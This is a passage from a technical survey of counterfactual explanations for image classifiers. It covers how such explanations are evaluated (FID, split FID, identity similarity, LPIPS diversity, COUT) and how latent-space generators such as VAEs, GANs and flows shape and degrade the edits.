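A different problem arises when FID compares the original photographs with their edited copies. The woman's edited photograph has the same hair, background and lighting as the original, so most of its features hardly change. If a method changes nothing, the two sets are identical and the FID is exactly 0. Adding the invisible pattern would probably give an FID close to 0 too.

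The 2023 ACE paper introduced split FID to correct this. Jeanneret and colleagues divide the photographs into two halves, edit one half and compare the results with the unedited other half, so that no face appears in both sets. They repeat this ten times and take the mean. The correction can change how methods rank. On age edits in CelebA-HQ, one version of ACE had a better FID than DiME (16.4 against 18.7) but a slightly worse split FID (28.2 against 27.8).

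Split FID still favours small edits, because unedited photographs are perfectly realistic. They no longer score 0, but on average no set of edits should score better. Comparing the edits with real images of the target class removes much of the unedited photographs' advantage, since a set of unsmiling faces differs from a set of smiling ones. *CounterFlow* reports the distance to both the original and target classes. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) compares its edits with separate training images from the target group, using the Kernel Inception Distance, a measure similar to FID whose standard estimate has no small-sample bias.

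### Closeness

For faces, the common test of closeness is whether the edit still shows the same person. A face recognition network converts the original and the edit into feature lists $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$, and their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x'))=\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x')\rVert}.$$

Face verification accuracy is the share of edits whose similarity to the original photograph exceeds 0.5. An unedited photograph has a similarity of 1, so it always passes, and a photograph altered only by the invisible pattern would almost certainly pass too.

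Methods with similar scores under the threshold can also differ widely in average similarity. On CelebA smiles, DiME scored 98.3 per cent and ACE 99.9 per cent, but their average similarities were 0.73 and 0.87. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average. For scenes without faces, they replace the face network with SimSiam, which learns image features without labels. Even so, worse images can have a higher average. ACE first makes a draft, which may contain visible artefacts, and then refines it. On CelebA-HQ smiles, the drafts averaged 0.92 and the refined images 0.89.

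Sparsity needs a different count. Rodríguez and colleagues proposed the mean number of attributes changed, as judged by an oracle. If $O_a(x)$ is the oracle's yes-or-no answer for attribute $a$, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{a}\mathbb{1}[O_a(x'_i)\neq O_a(x_i)].$$

Papers treat a lower number as better. The invisible pattern could score close to 0, since it targets the smile classifier and the oracle is a different network. A visible smile edit scores at least 1 if the oracle detects the smile, and often more because CelebA's labels overlap.

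In 2022 Jeanneret and colleagues pointed out that the measure can penalise methods for discovering spurious correlations. If a classifier relies on several correlated attributes, a method that reveals all of them gets a higher count of changed attributes than one that edits only the smile. They therefore proposed Correlation Difference, a test of explanation fidelity.

Some generators alter an image even without an instruction to edit it. A control run helps distinguish this damage from a successful edit. The chest X-ray paper measures how far the output drifts from the input when no change is requested. Ntrougkas and colleagues switch off the detector's guidance and find that none of the reconstructed images changes the classifier's label.

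### Variety

Most measures of diversity use the perceptual distance LPIPS, which scales the network's features at every position to the same length and adds up the weighted squared differences:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x,x')=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert w_l\odot\big(\hat\phi_l(x)_{hw}-\hat\phi_l(x')_{hw}\big)\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $\hat\phi_l$ denotes the scaled features of layer $l$, which cover a grid of $H_l$ by $W_l$ positions, and the weights $w_l$ come from training on human judgements of similarity. To measure diversity, Jeanneret and colleagues run DiME five times on each photograph and average the LPIPS over the ten possible pairs of results:

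$$\text{diversity}=\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{LPIPS}(x'_i,x'_j),\qquad M=5.$$

A higher value means the results look more different, whatever the difference is. Five images of the woman with the same smile in front of differently coloured walls would score well but give only one reason. An edit that raises the corners of her mouth and another that adds lipstick give two reasons, but may score lower because the resulting images differ only in a small patch. DiME's score also includes failed attempts, so a run that never flips the label can raise it.

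The background problem affects published results. DiME scored 0.213 and ACE scored 0.110, or 0.144 when adjusted to increase variety. Jeanneret and colleagues, who developed both methods, attribute part of DiME's lead to changes in regions that should have stayed the same, such as the background. A stricter test would list the attribute changes that the oracle detects in each edit and compare the lists, although it would miss any change the oracle cannot detect.

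### One protocol for 92,400 edits

Published scores are hard to compare because they come from different photographs, classifiers and settings. In 2023 Väth and colleagues applied the same protocol to six trained ImageNet classifiers and one untrained network. They took 50 photographs from each of six classes, such as cheetahs and burritos, and edited each photograph towards eleven target classes. This gave 3,300 edits per setting.

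The edits came from a diffusion model with two optional components, which made four settings. One component estimates a noise-free image and passes it to the classifier, because most classifiers are not trained on noisy images. The other takes the gradient of a separate robust classifier and adjusts it to lie within 30 degrees of the gradient of the classifier under study. Running the four settings on seven networks produced a total of 92,400 edits.

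The table shows results for edits between closely related classes, such as cheetah to leopard, with the noise-free estimate. Acceptance is the share of edits that the other trained classifiers assign to the target class, given as a range from the strictest classifier to the most lenient.

| Classifier under study | Flip rate with robust helper | Acceptance with helper | Flip rate without helper | Acceptance without helper |
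|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 66–76% | 84% | 65–76% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 98% | 3–10% |
| UNet | 99% | 36–57% | 95% | 5–30% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 83% | 1–20% |
| Swin | 90% | 30–64% | 71% | 1–28% |
| SimCLR | 45% | 7–20% | 57% | 1–3% |
| Untrained network | 0% | 14–23% | 0% | 0–4% |

For AlexNet, removing the helper lowered the flip rate by one point, but acceptance fell from at least 32 per cent to at most 10 per cent. Measuring only the flip rate would have missed this drop. Väth and colleagues conclude that without the helper, the method mostly produces adversarial examples.

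The untrained network's gradients contain no information about leopards, but with the helper, the other classifiers still put 14 to 23 per cent of its edits in the target class. The robust classifier must have supplied the target-class features in those edits. Some of the higher acceptance in the other rows may also come from the helper, which makes the edits weaker evidence about the classifier under study. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every edit that fails to flip the classifier, which would remove all the edits made for the untrained network.

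Removing the noise-free estimate lowered the flip rate by 58 points for ConvNeXt and 55 for Swin, which had not learned to handle noise, but did not change it for the robust network and the UNet, which had both been trained on noisy images. Choosing an unrelated target class, such as a plate of food for an image of an animal, lowered the flip rate for every trained classifier except SimCLR and made the other classifiers less likely to assign the edited images to the target class. A fair protocol should therefore fix the target classes in advance.

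The realism results are less convincing. Väth and colleagues interpret ConvNeXt's low FID as closeness to the target class, but they define FID as the distance between the original and edited images. ConvNeXt's edits were also among the smallest by LPIPS, so the low FID may only mean that the images changed little. They used 64 Inception features, so their values can't be compared with FIDs computed from the usual 2,048. They did not measure diversity because repeated runs would have taken too long.

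### Measures in papers of 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still report the flip rate, usually with FID or LPIPS, but they often add a score called COUT, which Khorram and Fuxin proposed in 2022. It ranks pixels by how much the edit changed them and copies them into the original in, say, $T=10$ steps, starting with the largest changes. If $p_c(t)$ is the classifier's score for class $c$ after step $t$, then

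$$A_c=\frac1T\Big[\tfrac12p_c(0)+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}p_c(t)+\tfrac12p_c(T)\Big],\qquad \text{COUT}=A_{\text{target}}-A_{\text{original}}.$$

The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when changing a few pixels is enough to flip the label. It can distinguish between methods with similar flip rates. In one test by Ntrougkas and colleagues, an older method scored 0.19 and their own scored 0.82, although both flipped nearly every image. However, an adversarial change confined to a few pixels would also score well.

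COUT varies as much between papers as the flip rate does. For DiME on CelebA-HQ smiles, the ACE paper reports 0.65 and Qiao and colleagues report −0.28. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses the same name for a score based on changes in the classifier's internal representation. It also computes FID and LPIPS a second time with robust networks. Qiao and colleagues use sFID to mean split FID, while *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses it for an FID computed over small sliding windows. That paper also counts how often a face detector finds no face in an edited image, which catches badly damaged images.

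Ntrougkas and colleagues argue that intermediate FID and LPIPS values are best, because a score of 0 means that nothing changed. They vary the strength of each method's edits and plot COUT against FID, so that readers can compare methods at the same FID. Their results table reports each method's best COUT at an FID between 10 and 30, a range they found to give visible edits that preserve identity. The curves are better evidence than the table, since a different range could change how the methods rank in the table.

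Qiao and colleagues also ask GPT-4o, a model that can read images, to rate the edits from 1 to 10. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared standard automatic measures with human ratings on three datasets and found generally weak correlations that varied between datasets. Combining more measures did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings. Bender, Kunz and colleagues call their own scores necessary but not sufficient. They first check whether retraining on the counterfactuals improves the classifier on real images, then look at randomly chosen examples, and consult the scores last.

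## Choosing a generator and searching its latent space

A search through a generator adjusts the latent code instead of the pixels, which for a photograph of 128 by 128 pixels might mean 512 numbers instead of 49,152. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Train a generator $G$ on many images of the right kind, along with an encoder $E$ that finds a code for any given image. This step does not involve the classifier.
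2. Encode the original image as $z=E(x)$.
3. Decode $z$, run the classifier on the image $G(z)$ and compute the loss.
4. Move $z$ a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then go back to step 3 until the label flips.
5. Output the final $G(z)$ as the counterfactual.

The loss is the penalty form with $G(z)$ in place of the edited image:

$$\min_z \; \lambda\,\ell(G(z),k)+d(x,G(z)).$$

Step 4 needs the gradient with respect to the code, which the chain rule supplies. Let $J$ be the generator's Jacobian, a table with one row for every pixel value and one column for every number in the code. Each entry gives the rate at which one pixel value changes as one code number rises. Then

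$$\nabla_z=J^\top\big(\lambda\nabla_{x'}\ell+\nabla_{x'}d\big),\qquad x'=G(z).$$

In practice a program never writes out $J$. It passes the gradient backwards through the classifier and then through the generator.

The effect on the image is easiest to see for the target logit alone. Let $g$ be the logit's gradient with respect to the pixels. A search over pixels would move the image along $g$. A latent search moves the code by $\eta J^\top g$ for some small step size $\eta$, and that moves the image by approximately

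$$\Delta x'\approx J\,(\eta J^\top g)=\eta\,JJ^\top g.$$

Multiplying $g$ by $JJ^\top$ removes every part of $g$ that small changes to the code cannot produce. If the generator has learned only faces, this should remove most of the invisible pattern that flipped the linear smile classifier.

The matrix $JJ^\top$ also reweights what remains. Suppose one code number turns the woman's head and another moves her lips, and a one-unit change in the head number alters the image ten times as much. If the classifier is equally sensitive to both movements, and they affect the image in perpendicular directions, then $JJ^\top$ multiplies the head movement by 100 and the lip movement by 1, so the search mostly turns her head. This preference comes from the generator's scaling, but the user will probably attribute it to the classifier.

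### A two-dimensional example

In a toy example, each image consists of two numbers. Realistic images vary along the first axis, and any movement along the second axis leaves the manifold. The classifier's gradient is $(0.1,\,5)$, and the aim is to lower the logit by 1.

In free space, the shortest step has length $1/\sqrt{0.1^2+5^2}$, about 0.2, and runs almost entirely along the second axis. For a generator whose outputs vary only along the first axis, $J=(1,0)^\top$ and $JJ^\top g=(0.1,\,0)$. The step along the manifold must therefore have length $1/0.1=10$, which makes it fifty times as long as the step in free space and almost perpendicular to it.

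The generator changes which counterfactual the search finds, as well as how it looks. In free space, a second classifier with gradient $(-0.1,\,5)$ has nearly the same counterfactual as the first, a step of 0.2 down the second axis. Along the manifold, the two classifiers need steps of 10 in opposite directions, so only the restricted search shows that they treat realistic images differently. But it hides that both are fifty times more sensitive to the second axis than to the first, which matters for adversarial attacks.

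Small errors in the generator matter too. If it has learned a line tilted by one degree towards the second axis, the logit changes by about 0.187 per unit of movement, so a step of 5.3 is enough. That step strays from the manifold by only 0.09, but this deviation accounts for nearly half of the fall in the logit. A search for the shortest route will tend to exploit such errors, because they shorten it.

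### Four early designs

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018) follow the basic procedure closely in *xGEMs*. They train a generator with an encoder, such as a VAE or a GAN with an added encoder network, on unlabelled images. The method needs only gradients from the classifier. It outputs the image at which the label flips and the images leading up to it. (The printed algorithm adds the gradient of the loss, but minimising the loss requires subtracting it.) They illustrate the method with points along a parabola and a classifier whose boundary is a straight line. An adversarial search can leave the curve to cross the line, while the latent search follows the curve across it.

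They also used the method to look for a spurious correlation. They trained two networks to distinguish black from blond hair in CelebA, one on all faces with either colour and the other only on black-haired men and blond women. They then used an oracle to check whether each counterfactual had changed the person's apparent gender. The gender changed for 17.0 per cent of faces with the first network and 43.2 per cent with the second. For blond women the share rose from 4.8 to 50.2 per cent, so the method responded to the planted bias.

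Even with the network trained on all the faces, 45.5 per cent of black-haired men changed gender. That network may have learned a milder version of the same correlation, since its training photographs were not balanced by gender. The generator may also have been trained on few blond men and produced women instead. The oracle's count cannot distinguish between these two causes. Joshi and colleagues list the dependence on the generator as a limitation.

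Samangouei, Saeedi and colleagues (2018), in *ExplainGAN*, replace the search with a network that makes the edit in one pass. They start from a two-class classifier and sort the training images by its predictions. Each class gets its own encoder, and a shared decoder turns a code into three outputs: a reconstruction of the original image, a transformed image $t$ in the other class, and a mask $m$ that marks the pixels to change. The method then blends the original with the transformed image:

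$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0, the result copies the original exactly, so the generator's weaknesses affect only the edited region.

Training rewards edits that the classifier assigns to the other class and that two discriminators, one for each class, classify as real. It penalises poor reconstructions, changes outside the mask, large or ragged masks, and mask values between 0 and 1. These penalties make the edit easy to see. For "eyeglasses", for example, the mask traces the glasses. But they also build in the assumption that the classifier relies on a small part of the image. Changing the prediction of a classifier that relies on overall brightness requires editing the whole image, which the mask penalties discourage.

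To test whether the edits contain what a classifier needs, Samangouei and colleagues replaced real training images with edited ones and retrained the classifier. For eyeglasses, accuracy on real test images fell from 96.5 per cent to between 93.6 and 96.2 per cent, depending on which images they replaced. For moustaches, it fell from 83.9 per cent to between 71.4 and 76.7 per cent. The moustache edits evidently lack something that real photographs provide, even if they look convincing.

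*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) produces a series of images instead of one. Its network takes a photograph and a requested probability. For the unsmiling woman, a user could ask for versions to which the classifier assigns a 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent probability of smiling. The method divides the range of probabilities into equal bins and gives the generator the number of the requested bin $c$, so that $x'=G(E(x),c)$.

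Training has three objectives. A discriminator tests whether the images are realistic for their bin. A second loss compares the requested probability with the classifier's output. The third objective is consistency, which means that requesting no change should return the original photograph and reversing an edit should restore it. The method needs a two-class classifier's outputs and gradients, but no access to its internal layers.

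A series helps when the change in the nearest counterfactual is too faint to make out. The user can see where the label flips, then see the same change more strongly further along. Singla and colleagues also tested the series on chest X-rays, using a classifier for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). They measured the heart in each edited image and found that it grew as the requested probability rose, in line with the medical definition. The requested and actual probabilities agreed almost perfectly for age in faces, but less closely for smiles and cardiomegaly. *DISSECT* (2021) points out that the method finds only one way of switching the classifier's output.

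Dombrowski and others use a normalising flow as the generator in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals*. This network turns simple random noise into realistic data through a diffeomorphism, a smooth mapping with a smooth inverse. The code has as many numbers as the image, and every image has exactly one code. Encoding a photograph and then decoding it therefore returns the same photograph, apart from rounding errors. A VAE does not guarantee this. The search is again gradient descent on the code.

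An invertible generator can produce any array of pixels from some code, so it shrinks the search's steps in unrealistic directions but does not rule them out. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the flow has squeezed the second axis to a hundredth of the width of the first, so that $J$ has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then $JJ^\top g=(0.1,\,0.0005)$. Lowering the logit by 1 now takes a step of 8 along the manifold and 0.04 off it. That looks like a realistic edit, but the movement off the manifold still accounts for a fifth of the change in the logit. Whether the result counts as an explanation depends on how tightly the flow squeezes the directions in which real images do not vary.

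Flows are still in use. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a flow that also takes as input the level of agreement among an ensemble of classifiers. *LeapFactual* (2025) and *CounterFlow* use flow matching, a newer way to train a continuous path from noise to images.

| Design | What it trains | What it needs from the classifier | Output |
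|---|---|---|---|
| xGEMs | A generator and encoder, once per image collection | Gradients during each search | The image where the label flips, and the steps leading to it |
| ExplainGAN | Two encoders, a decoder and two discriminators, for each classifier | Two classes; predictions and gradients during training | An edited image and a mask, in one pass |
| Progressive Exaggeration | An encoder, a conditional generator and a discriminator, for each classifier | Two classes; probabilities and gradients during training | A series of images at chosen probabilities, one pass each |
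| Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals | An invertible flow, once per image collection | Gradients during each search | One edited image per search |

### Searching for each image or training a network to edit

Each step of a search runs the generator and the classifier forwards and backwards, and a search may take hundreds of steps. *CeFlow* (2023), which presents a method for tabular data, calls such searches too slow for interactive use. Its method avoids the search by encoding a record with a normalising flow and adding a scaled vector that moves the code towards the other class. The vector's direction comes from the average codes of the two classes.

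ExplainGAN and Progressive Exaggeration build the classifier into the training of their one-pass networks, so the explainer is out of date if a developer retrains the classifier. If training an explainer takes a day and a search takes 30 seconds per image, the explainer saves time only after about 2,900 images. A company that explains every decision of a stable classifier would soon reach that number, but a developer comparing ten versions might not.

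Sharing a generator also makes it easier to compare classifiers. Joshi and colleagues compared two network designs at several stages of training, using about 4,000 faces and a single generator. Because every search for a given face started from the same code, differences between the counterfactuals came from the classifiers or the search. With two separately trained explainers, some of the differences could come from the explainers' training.

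A search can continue until the label flips, but it may exploit a quirk that affects only a single photograph. A one-pass network is less likely to rely on such quirks because it has to learn edits that work across thousands of photographs, but it may fail to flip the label of a new one. It may also miss a fault that affects only a few images, such as a classifier's response to a rare type of sunglasses.

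Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) combine parts of both in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*. They keep a pretrained GAN fixed and train only a small network that predicts how to shift a code to change the classifier's prediction for a chosen attribute. The GAN need not have been trained on the same photographs as the classifier, so it can be used with several classifiers, and each new one requires only another small network. The shifts also change attributes other than the chosen one. Alipour and colleagues consider this realistic, since attributes such as age and baldness do occur together, but the user must still work out which change flipped the label.

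### Distances and directions in latent space

A small change to the latent code can change the image a lot. For small $\Delta z$, the squared distance between the images is about $\Delta z^\top J^\top J\,\Delta z$, which equals the squared distance between the codes only if $J^\top J$ is the identity matrix. In the earlier example, one latent unit of head turn moves the image ten times as far as one unit of lip movement, but a penalty on latent distance is the same for both.

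Singla and colleagues measured how much the two distances can differ. For each image with an edited smile, they checked whether its latent code was closer to the original's than to the codes of edits made from other people's photographs. This was true 88.2 per cent of the time for their version of xGEMs and 88.0 per cent for Progressive Exaggeration. On face verification, however, Progressive Exaggeration scored 85.3 per cent and xGEMs scored zero, a failure that did not show up at all in the latent-space scores. They attribute the zero to the VAE's blurry images, so it reflects a poor decoder at least as much as a poor distance.

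Some methods still penalise latent distance because pixel distance is also flawed. How well this works depends on how evenly the generator spreads meaningful changes across the latent space.

A search can also move the code into regions that the generator's training barely covered. Kirilenko and colleagues mention this risk for VAEs, whose training keeps codes close to a standard normal distribution. In 512 dimensions, codes drawn from that distribution have lengths close to $\sqrt{512}$, or about 22.6, and very few differ from this by more than 2. If the search stretches a code to a length of 30, the decoder still produces an image, but its training did little to determine what that image should contain. The classifier was not trained on such images either, so its confidence on them is unreliable.

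Adding a penalty on long codes limits the drift, but the most probable code under the bell-shaped distribution is all zeros, so a heavy penalty pulls every photograph towards the same decoded face. The penalty also adds another weight to tune.

### Gaps between classes

Some classes have no realistic images between them. For example, hardly any photograph of a face shows half-formed glasses. The manifold of realistic images is then in separate pieces. A standard generator takes its codes from one connected region and is continuous, so a small change to the code produces a small change in the image. If the search moves gradually from a face without glasses to the same face with them, the generator has to produce something in between.

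Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, prove a version of this for defences against adversarial examples. Suppose the codes come from a mixture of $n_Z$ bell-shaped distributions and the realistic images form $n_X$ pieces, separated by gaps that are wide compared with the noise in the data. If $n_Z<n_X$, no continuous generator can reproduce the right number of pieces, however it is trained. It must also give some images a probability density above a threshold that their true density stays below. The theorem does not show how common such images are.

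Searches for counterfactuals are especially prone to this problem because the classifier's boundary usually lies in the gap, so a search that stops when the label first changes usually ends there. In the handwritten-digit examples in *xGEMs*, the classifier's label changed first to 8 on the way from a 5 to a 7, even though Joshi and colleagues thought the images at that stage looked like 7s. This result shows only how the classifier treats shapes that people seldom write.

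The problem is less serious for smiles. A real mouth passes through every stage between a neutral expression and a smile, so the images in between can be realistic. Whether latent search suits a classifier therefore depends partly on its classes, and good results on smiles are weak evidence that it will work for eyeglasses or digits.

A mixture with enough components would satisfy the theorem's condition, but it would not help a gradient search, which moves in small steps and would still have to cross the gap. ExplainGAN does not have to cross it because its decoder generates the image in the other class directly.

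### Failures on handwritten digits

Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022) found in *Clarity* that gradient searches often failed even on MNIST digits, which are small, simple and easy for a VAE to reproduce. They used an adversarially trained classifier and stopped each search when the target probability reached 99 per cent or after 500 steps. Searching over pixels to turn a 5 into a 1 gave a noisy image that did not look like any digit.

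They then tried REVISE, a 2019 method by Joshi and colleagues that searches a VAE's latent space with nearly the same loss as xGEMs. With codes of 16 numbers, the images were cleaner and usually better. But one was ambiguous, and another was an arbitrary symbol to which the classifier assigned at least a 99 per cent probability of being a 1. Averaging the loss over 50 classifiers, which should cancel out the quirks of each one, made little difference.

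To find out why, Theobald and colleagues took the latent codes of two digits from different classes, moved in a straight line from one to the other, and recorded the probability of the target class along the way. They repeated this with 50 classifiers trained on images and 50 trained on the codes. With the classifiers trained on images, the probability stayed near 0, jumped abruptly and then stayed near 1, sometimes with extra peaks, whereas with those trained on codes it rose smoothly.

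They call the flat stretches a plateau effect and offer an explanation. Real digits leave large empty spaces between classes in pixel space, and training encourages a classifier to make its transition there as steep as possible. The VAE devotes most of its latent space to realistic digits and squeezes the empty spaces into thin layers, which makes the transition even steeper in latent space. A search that enters such a layer reaches 99 per cent almost immediately and stops before the image convincingly resembles the target class.

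Requiring high confidence does little to improve realism if the classifier is steep. Suppose $t$ runs from 0 at the original digit to 1 at a real digit of the target class, and the logit is $a(t-0.5)$. A probability of 99 per cent requires a logit of about 4.6. With $a=100$, the search stops at $t=0.55$, where the image is probably still a blend of two digits. With $a=20$, it continues to $t=0.73$. Cross-entropy does not prevent the search from ending too soon, although it does keep it from stalling at the start.

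*Clarity* responds by training the classifiers on the codes. It encodes the image as $z$ and minimises

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell_m(z',k)+\lambda\,d(z,z')$$

over the new code $z'$, where $\ell_m$ is the cross-entropy loss of the $m$-th latent classifier. The decoder runs only once, at the end, which makes the search up to ten times faster than REVISE. Both ingredients seem to be necessary. A single latent classifier turned a 6 into a realistic 3 but still produced a flawed 1 from a 5, and an ensemble of latent classifiers corrected it. The price was some accuracy. The latent classifiers scored 96 per cent on MNIST, compared with about 99 per cent for those trained on images. In the conference version of 2024, Theobald and colleagues report 98 per cent.

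The evidence that the plateau causes the failures is weaker. Theobald and colleagues present it as a conjecture, and they support the method with example images, not quality scores, after choosing $\lambda$ by eye for every method. Smoothness is also not the only difference between the latent classifiers and the image classifiers. The latent classifiers take only 16 numbers as input, all of which the decoder can turn into visible features, so they have no pixel-level noise to respond to. That alone might explain the better digits. A simple two-class experiment could help separate the explanations. Dividing an image classifier's logit by five would flatten its transition without changing the direction of the logit's gradient. If the digits improved, stopping too early was at least part of the problem.

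On CelebA the task was to change hair colour and leave everything else alone. In 2022 Theobald and colleagues judged the results of *Clarity* and the REVISE ensemble similar overall, though REVISE sometimes changed a person's gender or added make-up. They called these findings preliminary because their VAE produced blurry images. They also found that penalising latent distance worked better than penalising pixel distance on these faces, but the choice made little difference on MNIST. In the 2024 version, which used a larger latent space, they concluded more firmly that REVISE distorts faces more often than *Clarity*.

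*Clarity* cannot explain a classifier that already exists. It makes predictions from the VAE's codes, so it cannot use anything the encoder discards, including shortcuts that an ordinary image classifier might rely on. Theobald and colleagues accept this limit and present it as a classifier that is explainable by design. A hospital could adopt it in place of its current X-ray classifier, but the new model's counterfactuals would not show why the old one had flagged a particular patient.

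## Why early generators lost image detail and identity

A method that searches a latent space has to rebuild the photograph from its code before it can edit anything, and the rebuilt picture usually differs from the original. Let $x$ be the photograph of the unsmiling woman, $\hat x=G(E(x))$ the image decoded from her code before the search starts, and $x'$ the counterfactual. The total change has two parts:

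$$x-x'=\underbrace{(x-\hat x)}_{\text{reconstruction error}}+\underbrace{(\hat x-x')}_{\text{intended edit}}.$$

If the generator was trained without the classifier, as in xGEMs, the reconstruction error is the same whichever classifier is being explained. But a viewer who compares $x$ with $x'$ sees only the sum of this error and the change made to alter the classifier's output.

The decoder's error can easily be larger than the edit itself. Redrawing the woman's mouth changed 1,080 numbers by 0.3 each, an L2 length of about 9.9. Suppose the decoder is also off by 0.05, or 13 grey levels, on each of the photograph's 49,152 numbers. That error has an L2 length of 11.1, and its L1 length is 2,458, more than seven times the edit's 324.

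The classifier's output splits in the same way. If $s$ is the logit for "smiling", then

$$s(x')-s(x)=\big[s(\hat x)-s(x)\big]+\big[s(x')-s(\hat x)\big].$$

For the linear classifier with weights of ±0.01, an error of 0.05 per number shifts the logit by about 0.1 if the signs of the errors are random, but by 24.6 if every sign matches that of the corresponding weight. The woman's logit was −2, so an error with about 8 per cent of that worst-case effect would flip the label before the search began. Blur systematically removes fine texture across the image, which matters to any classifier that uses texture.

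One of CelebA's 40 attributes is "Blurry". Jeanneret and colleagues used DiVE to make photographs blurry and remarked that its VAE helps with this task because it blurs its input anyway. They also noticed that the VAE's blur looks different from the blur in CelebA's own photographs. Someone shown only the original and the result could not tell how much of the blur was added to change the classifier's output and how much the VAE would have added anyway.

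Joshi and colleagues print the reconstruction $\hat x$ between the original and edited faces, so a reader can compare it with the counterfactual. In one experiment, the counterfactuals for a hair-colour classifier trained on biased data changed the background more than the hair. Comparison with the reconstruction makes it less likely that these changes were already present before the edit, though the generator may still have tied background to hair colour. The example faces may not be typical, since they were chosen partly by the confidence for the reconstructed image. Joshi and colleagues also plot the classifier's confidence against distance from the reconstruction, so the distance excludes reconstruction error.

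Adding the reconstruction error back to the edited image gives $x'+(x-\hat x)$, which restores details such as earrings and background where nothing has moved. But if the edit lifts the corners of the mouth, the sharp lip edges from the original stay in their old place as a ghost beside the new ones. The classifier may also label the combined image differently from $x'$, so the method would have to classify it again.

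### Detail that never reaches the code

In DiVE, Rodríguez and colleagues used codes of 128 numbers, one for every 384 numbers in the photograph, so some information has to be lost. For example, a linear autoencoder trained to minimise the average squared error keeps the directions in which the photographs vary most and discards those in which they vary least.

If the lighting makes all 49,152 numbers in a photograph 0.05 higher or lower than average, with equal chance, it contributes $49{,}152\times0.05^2$, or about 123, to the variance. An earring that changes 100 numbers by 0.5, and that one person in a hundred wears, contributes about 0.25. Storing the lighting reduces the average error roughly 500 times as much as storing the earring. Deep encoders are not linear, but training them to minimise average error also favours storing the lighting. Scars, hats and hands near the chin are rare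 too, as are many of the features that distinguish one person from another.

Jeanneret and colleagues blame this compression for much of the damage in earlier methods, arguing that a latent-space method has to discard outlier data and cannot restore it. In their examples of removing the bags under people's eyes, DiVE and their own diffusion method both produce successful explanations, but they say DiVE keeps less fine detail in the hair, hands and background.

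A longer code would not necessarily solve the problem. Rodríguez and colleagues tried codes of 64, 128 and 256 numbers and chose 128. They explain that unneeded numbers do not help a VAE because of the penalty on its codes. If a number reduces reconstruction error by less than it adds to the penalty, the encoder gives it the same distribution for every photograph, so it carries no information. The penalty can also make useful numbers uninformative, so Rodríguez and colleagues repeatedly lowered and raised it during training.

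### Why the decoder blurs

Suppose the code records that the woman has dark hair with light strands, but not where each strand lies. A certain pixel is then equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the decoder outputs $a$, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac12a^2+\tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

This is smallest at $a=0.5$, where it equals 0.25; choosing either real value would give 0.5. The best output under squared error is therefore a grey that occurs in neither possible photograph. A decoder that outputs such an average for every uncertain pixel turns hair into a smooth patch.

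By design, a VAE's encoder gives similar photographs overlapping ranges of codes, which increases the uncertainty about which face a code came from. When a code could have come from several faces, the decoder still has to produce one image, so it produces something like their average.

Using absolute error does not solve the problem. For the fifty-fifty pixel, every value from 0 to 1 has the same expected absolute error. If the pixel is light with a probability of 40 per cent, expected squared error is lowest at 0.4, while expected absolute error is lowest at 0, so the decoder avoids the grey but deletes the strand. *DISSECT* describes the reconstruction loss of Progressive Exaggeration as an L1 distance, which has this weakness, although the method also uses a discriminator to penalise unrealistic results.

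DiVE replaces the pixel comparison with a perceptual one, based on a pretrained network's features. Two patterns of strands that differ only by a one-pixel shift should have similar texture features, whereas a grey patch has different ones. The decoder therefore gets a lower loss by drawing strands, even if they are in the wrong places. This means a perceptual loss can improve realism without recovering everything the encoder discarded, and some of the new detail may not appear in any real photograph.

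### What disentangling costs

A code is disentangled if each number controls one attribute, so that a search can change the smile and leave the hair alone. Researchers encourage this by strengthening the VAE's penalty on codes. Averaged over the training images, that penalty breaks into three terms:

$$I(x;z)+\mathrm{TC}(z)+\sum_j\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\Vert\,p(z_j)\big).$$

The mutual information $I(x;z)$ measures how much information the code contains about the image. The total correlation $\mathrm{TC}(z)$ measures how strongly the code's numbers depend on one another. The last term measures how much the distribution $q(z_j)$ of each individual number differs from the standard bell curve $p(z_j)$.

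Multiplying the whole penalty by a factor $\beta$ above 1 discourages dependence between the numbers, but it also limits how much information the code carries about the image, so reconstructions get worse. Rodríguez and colleagues adopted the β-TCVAE, which puts the extra weight only on the total correlation. They credit it with better disentanglement and less loss of reconstruction quality.

Using the β-TCVAE in xGEM showed little benefit to sparsity. When editing age, the average number of attributes changed fell only from 6.92 to 6.70. The researchers suggest that dividing concepts more finely might make edits less sparse, presumably because one visible change can then require changing several numbers.

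### Photographs that a GAN cannot reproduce

A GAN does not have to average, because its discriminator rejects grey patches, but nothing in basic GAN training requires the generator to reproduce a particular photograph. A generator with a 512-number code can produce only images on a surface of at most 512 dimensions within the 49,152-dimensional pixel space, and a real photograph almost never lies exactly on that surface. A flat surface of 512 dimensions captures, on average, about 1 per cent of the squared length of a detail that points in a random direction in pixel space.

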